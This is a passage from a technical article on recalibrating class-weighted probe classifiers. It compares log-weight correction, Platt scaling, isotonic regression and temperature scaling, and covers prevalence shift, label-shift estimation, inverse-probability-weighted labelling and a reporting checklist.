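Subtracting log w from the logit sets A = −log w and B = 1, so neither has to be estimated. In the running example, this moves group A's logit from +1.80 to −2.09, a probability of 11%. Caplin and colleagues argue that where this kind of correction applies, it is preferable to general rescaling because it requires no further estimation and leaves less room for choosing a wrong functional form.

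Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024) point out in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* that the equivalent correction for undersampled data cannot account for any error in the original model. If weighting raised the logits by only 3 because of a strong penalty, subtracting log 49 (about 3.89) would make the odds too low by a factor of 2.4.

### Refitting the intercept

A builder who is unsure of the size of the shift can estimate A from labelled cases and keep B = 1. The fitted A, called the calibration intercept, corrects any constant shift in the logits, including one from a change in prevalence, but leaves their spread unchanged.

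The labelled cases must come from the population in which the builder will use the probe, and the probe must not have trained on them. A balanced test set would produce an intercept for a population that is half positive.

### Platt scaling

Platt scaling estimates both A and B. John Platt designed it in 1999 for support vector machines, a type of classifier whose output can be any real number. The method also corrects the simplest kind of overfitting, because it can shrink the logits as well as shift them.

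For a weighted probe, Platt scaling should take the logit of the score s as its input, not s itself. Phelps and colleagues prove that ordinary Platt scaling applied to probabilities cannot properly calibrate a model that fits its undersampled training data perfectly. The same argument applies to class weights. If a probe fits its weighted training data perfectly, the true logit is logit s − log w, which is linear in logit s but not in s.

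With w = 49, true probabilities of 2%, 10% and 50% correspond to scores of 0.50, 0.845 and 0.98. A logistic regression that takes the score as its input and gets the 2% and 10% cases right will give the 50% case a probability of only 18%. With the logit of the score as its input, it can get all three right.

Phelps and colleagues also describe an exception. Platt scaling on the untransformed scores is correct if a model pushes its estimates towards 0.5 in a particular S-shaped way. For more general errors, they recommend replacing the straight line with a smooth curve fitted to the logits. But their simulations used calibration sets of 100,000 and a million cases, far more than most probe builders will have.

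In a small calibration set, the probe may separate the positives and negatives perfectly. The fitted slope then grows without limit, and the probabilities approach 0 and 1. Platt's original version reduces this problem by using targets slightly above 0 and slightly below 1, for example 11/12 instead of 1 when there are ten positives.

### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression replaces the straight-line assumption with a weaker one, that the probability never falls as the score rises. It is the same monotone refit used in the discussion of the Brier score, but to get forecasts, a builder has to fit it on one set of labelled cases and apply it to others.

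The result is a step function, so many cases with different scores get the same probability. Every step above zero must contain at least one positive, so ten positives allow at most 11 distinct probabilities. Cases that score below the lowest positive get a probability of exactly 0. If the highest-scoring calibration case is positive, new cases that score above it get exactly 1. NLL becomes infinite if even one positive case gets a probability of 0 or one negative case gets a probability of 1.

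The ties can also leave parts of a review queue without an order. A builder who needs both an order and a probability should sort by the original logit and use the isotonic output only as the probability.

### Why temperature scaling fails

Temperature scaling, a popular method for neural networks, divides every logit by a positive number T, which the builder chooses to minimise NLL on labelled data. It is the straight-line formula with A = 0 and B = 1/T.

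Temperature scaling can't correct for a class weight. Group A's logit has to move from +1.80 to −2.09, but temperature scaling divides the logit by a positive number, which can't change its sign. *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (2026) notes the same property in a different setting, where temperature scaling leaves every decision at a cutoff of 0.5 unchanged.

In the running example, the best temperature is about 0.63. It raises group A's score from 0.858 to 0.945, further from the true probability of 0.11, because group B is much larger and lowering its score reduces the total loss by more than raising group A's score increases it. Temperature scaling lowers NLL only from 0.544 to 0.525, while subtracting log 49 lowers it to 0.085.

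Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar found a milder version of this problem in image classifiers (*Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, 2019). After temperature scaling, the classifiers' average predictions still differed systematically from the true class shares. Adding a constant for each class largely fixed this. With two classes, temperature scaling with these added constants is equivalent to Platt scaling.

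The next table applies each method to the two weighted probes from the earlier discussion of calibration slopes, assuming unlimited labelled data. The true probabilities are 0.11 and 0.01.

| Method | Well-fitted probe (A, B) | Overfitted probe (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw weighted score | 0.858, 0.331 | 0.918, 0.070 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.945, 0.248 | 0.895, 0.091 |
| Subtracting log 49 | 0.11, 0.01 | 0.186, 0.0015 |
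| Refitting the intercept | 0.11, 0.01 | 0.186, 0.0015 |
| Platt scaling on logits | 0.11, 0.01 | 0.11, 0.01 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.11, 0.01 | 0.11, 0.01 |

Platt scaling is exact here partly because a straight line can always pass through two points. Real probes have errors that a line can't fully correct, and in the experiments covered earlier, recalibration did not always fix the resampled models.

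### Moving to a new prevalence

A balanced probe's score of 0.9 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.1 = 9, which multiplies the odds that a case is positive by 9. If one case in a thousand is positive, the odds rise from 1:999 to 9:999, a probability of 0.9%. At a prevalence of 20%, the same score corresponds to a probability of 69%.

For any class weight, the builder adds the expected intercept given earlier, with the deployment prevalence π_new in place of the test prevalence:

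logit p = z − log w + logit π_new − logit π_train.

With balanced weighting, this is simply z + logit π_new.

The best cutoff also depends on prevalence. If a miss is still as bad as 20 false alarms, lowering the prevalence from 2% to 0.1% raises the cutoff on the balanced score from 0.71 to 0.98, and group A is no longer worth flagging. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023), which studies 30 medical classification tasks, recommends estimating the deployment prevalence first, then recalibrating, then setting the decision rule.

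All this assumes, like Elkan's conversion between base rates, that the distribution of activations within each class is the same in training and in use. Statisticians call a change in class proportions alone label shift or prior probability shift. The assumption is plausible if the builder simply removed most of the negatives from a random sample of real traffic, but much less so if the builder wrote the training prompts or if users change how they phrase harmful requests. In the transfer experiments on published probes, the change in prevalence alone often did not explain the change in calibration.

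### Estimating the new prevalence without labels

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker proposed a way to estimate the deployment prevalence from unlabelled cases in 2002. As Alexandari and colleagues describe it, the method repeats two steps:

1. Use the current estimate of the prevalence to convert each case's score into a probability.
2. Average those probabilities, and use the average as the new estimate.

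The procedure starts with the training prevalence as its estimate and stops when the estimate no longer changes. Alexandari and colleagues prove that the likelihood it maximises is concave, so the procedure can't get stuck at a local maximum below the global one.

Suppose the prevalence in the running example rises from 2% to 10% and the classes themselves don't change. Then 13.7% of cases fall into group A, up from 10%. The initial probabilities of 0.11 and 0.01 average 2.4% across all cases. The estimated prevalence reaches 6.6% after ten rounds and 9.9% after 30, then settles at 10%. This method also converged to the true value in an experiment in *Unsupervised Recalibration* (2019), where the prevalence was 50% in training and 5% in testing. Counting the cases the classifier labelled positive did not reliably converge to the true value.

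The method needs calibrated inputs, so it is easy to misuse with a weighted probe. If the builder enters the raw weighted scores and a training prevalence of 2%, the estimate goes to 100%. Even group B's score of 0.331 is far above 2%, so every case counts as evidence that positives have become more common. The builder can avoid this by subtracting log w first or by entering the raw balanced scores with a starting prevalence of 50%.

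Alexandari and colleagues recommend recalibrating on held-out data with a method that includes a constant term. They then set the training prevalence to the average recalibrated probability on that data rather than the share of positive labels, so that the estimated prevalence doesn't change when nothing has changed. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) adds that the classifier also has to be reasonably accurate.

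For rare events, the estimate can be too noisy to use even if every assumption holds. With 10,000 unlabelled cases and a true prevalence of 2%, the 95% interval in the running example is about 0.7% to 3.3%. If the true prevalence were 0.1%, the method couldn't distinguish it from zero.

A small change in the negatives causes an even larger error. Suppose the true prevalence is 0.1%, but 10.1% of negatives now fall into group A instead of 9.1%. The method attributes the additional high scores to positives and estimates a prevalence of 2.3%. It then gives group A a probability of 12.4%, when the true figure is 0.5%. More unlabelled data would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

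According to *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (2017), the method also finds the true prevalence if the distributions within the classes change but the ratio between them stays the same for every input. The change in the example breaks this condition too, because group A becomes weaker evidence for the event.

### When only the new prevalence is known

Sometimes a builder knows the deployment prevalence from an audit or another source but has no labels for individual cases. Banks often face the same problem because they can estimate how many borrowers will default but don't know which ones. Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, shows that matching the known prevalence is not enough to determine the probabilities.

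Suppose an audit of the running example finds that the prevalence has risen to 10%, but group A still contains only 10% of all cases. If each class were still split between the groups as before, group A would now contain 13.7%. The label shift assumption must therefore be wrong. The usual formula, which relies on it, would give probabilities of 40% for group A and 5.2% for group B, and these average 8.7% across all cases instead of 10%. At least three other rules match the audit.

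| Rule | Group A | Group B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply every probability by 5 | 55% | 5% | 10% |
| Add the same constant to every logit | 45% | 6.2% | 10% |
| Keep AUROC at 0.730 | 51% | 5.4% | 10% |

Tasche considers preserving the AUROC a sensible compromise between assumptions that restrict the answer too much and those that restrict it too little. The assumption may still be wrong, because the probe might rank cases less well in the new population. Labels from that population are needed to tell which row is closest.

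Comparing the score distributions is still an easy check that needs no labels. It can rule out label shift but can't confirm it, because a change in the negatives can produce the same overall distribution as a change in prevalence.

### How many labels does recalibration take?

When the event is rare, the number of positives limits how precisely the intercept can be estimated. With ten positives in a random sample from the running example, the 95% interval extends about 0.64 on either side of the intercept, so the odds are uncertain by a factor of about 1.9 in each direction. With 100 positives, the factor is about 1.2.

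For group A, ten positives give a range of about 6% to 19% around the true 11%. This is too wide to tell someone their risk, but it may be enough for a decision. If one miss is as bad as 20 false alarms, the threshold is 4.8%, and the whole range lies above it. The corresponding range for group B goes up to only 1.9%, so the builder can already tell that only group A should be flagged.

Finding ten positives takes about 500 random labels at a prevalence of 2% and 10,000 at 0.1%. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a random sample of 1,000 labels has a 37% chance of containing no positives. With very few positives, it is usually better to refit only the intercept, since estimating the slope takes more data. If the interval for the intercept includes −log w, the simple correction is consistent with the labels and can be kept.

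### Labelling more of the high scores

A builder can find positives faster by labelling a larger share of the high-scoring cases. Suppose the builder in the running example labels 500 of the 1,000 cases in group A and 500 of the 9,000 in group B. This yields about 60 positives, compared with 20 in a random sample of 1,000. But 6% of the labelled cases are positive, three times the true prevalence.

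Inverse-probability weights correct for this by counting each labelled case as the number of cases it stands for. Each case from group A counts as 2, because the builder labelled half the group, and each case from group B counts as 18. The 55 positives from group A then represent 110, and the 5 from group B represent 90, which adds up to the true total of 200.

These weights make the sample resemble the population. They depend on how the builder chose the cases, whereas the class weights that caused the original problem depend on the labels.

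The weights add uncertainty, because one positive more or less in group B changes the estimated total by 18. In this example, the weighted intercept is almost exactly as uncertain as one from a random sample of 1,000, with the odds uncertain by a factor of 1.56 instead of 1.57. The enriched sample helps more if the probe ranks well. If group A contained 90% of the positives instead of 55%, the factor would fall from 1.61 to 1.35.

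The builder can sometimes omit the weights. If the choice of cases depended only on the score, the share of positives at each score is the same in the sample as in the population, so a map of the right shape is correct without weights. The factor in the original example then falls to 1.31. But the weights protect against errors from a map of the wrong shape. For example, if the builder refits only the intercept of the overfitted probe, the unweighted fit predicts 127 positives in the population, while the weighted fit predicts 200.

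*PROBE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a database system that uses this approach to answer questions about text and images. Checking every candidate with a language model would take a lot of computation, so the system has the model label a small sample and trains a logistic regression with balanced class weights on another model's hidden states. In one query, only five of 230,400 candidates match, so a random sample of 10% would have a 59% chance of missing all five.

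The system therefore uses 60% of its labels in a targeted search for positives and trains on the results. The rest go to a calibration sample. To draw this sample, the system sorts the remaining candidates into up to ten groups by score and selects a known share of each group, so it can calculate an inverse-probability weight for every calibration case.

It then fits a version of Platt scaling to both samples at once. The samples share a slope, so the many positives from the search help estimate it. But the samples have separate intercepts, because the search makes positives far too common in the training sample. The system discards the training intercept and uses the one from the weighted calibration sample, which makes the predicted number of matches equal the weighted number observed. To avoid scoring training cases with a model that has already seen their labels, it retrains the model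 several times, leaving out some cases each time.

If the calibration sample contains no positives, this fit would give every candidate a probability of zero. Zhao and colleagues instead calculate a 95% upper limit on the number of positives and assume that the true number is 15% of that limit. For example, if 300 random labels include no positives, the upper limit is about 1% and the assumed prevalence is 0.15%. The 15% is a rule of thumb, so the resulting probabilities are rough guesses.

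Over 14 queries, calibration lowered the ECE from 0.213 to 0.057. It also raised the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.691 to 0.762, because the system uses the probabilities to decide which candidates to send to the language model. Replacing the straight line with a flexible curve lowered the F1 to 0.744. This is some evidence that the straight line works better when positives are scarce, although the system had already adjusted the scores based on similar candidates. Because the system learns from the language model's labels, its probabilities estimate those labels, which may be wrong.

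### A reporting checklist

A report on a weighted probe should include the following.

- **Training:** the class counts, the value of w, any resampling, and the type and strength of the penalty.
- **Populations:** the prevalence in the training, test and deployment populations, and how the builder obtained each figure.
- **Ranking:** AUROC, recall at the review budget or false positive rate that reviewers can handle, and the number of positives behind each estimate.
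- **Cutoff:** the rule that sets it, the number of independent negatives used, the unit on which false alarms count, and the false alarm rate on new data.
- **Meaning of the output:** either "score" or "probability", and for a probability, the population to which it applies.
- **Recalibration:** the method, whether its input is the logit, the number of labelled positives, and any inverse-probability weights.
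- **Change of prevalence:** the formula, the source of the new prevalence, and the evidence that the classes themselves are unchanged.
- **Calibration:** the intercept and slope before and after recalibration, a reliability diagram, and the Brier score and NLL next to their baselines, all on cases that played no part in training or recalibration.
- **Stored data:** the logits at full precision, so that others can correct the scores without creating ties.
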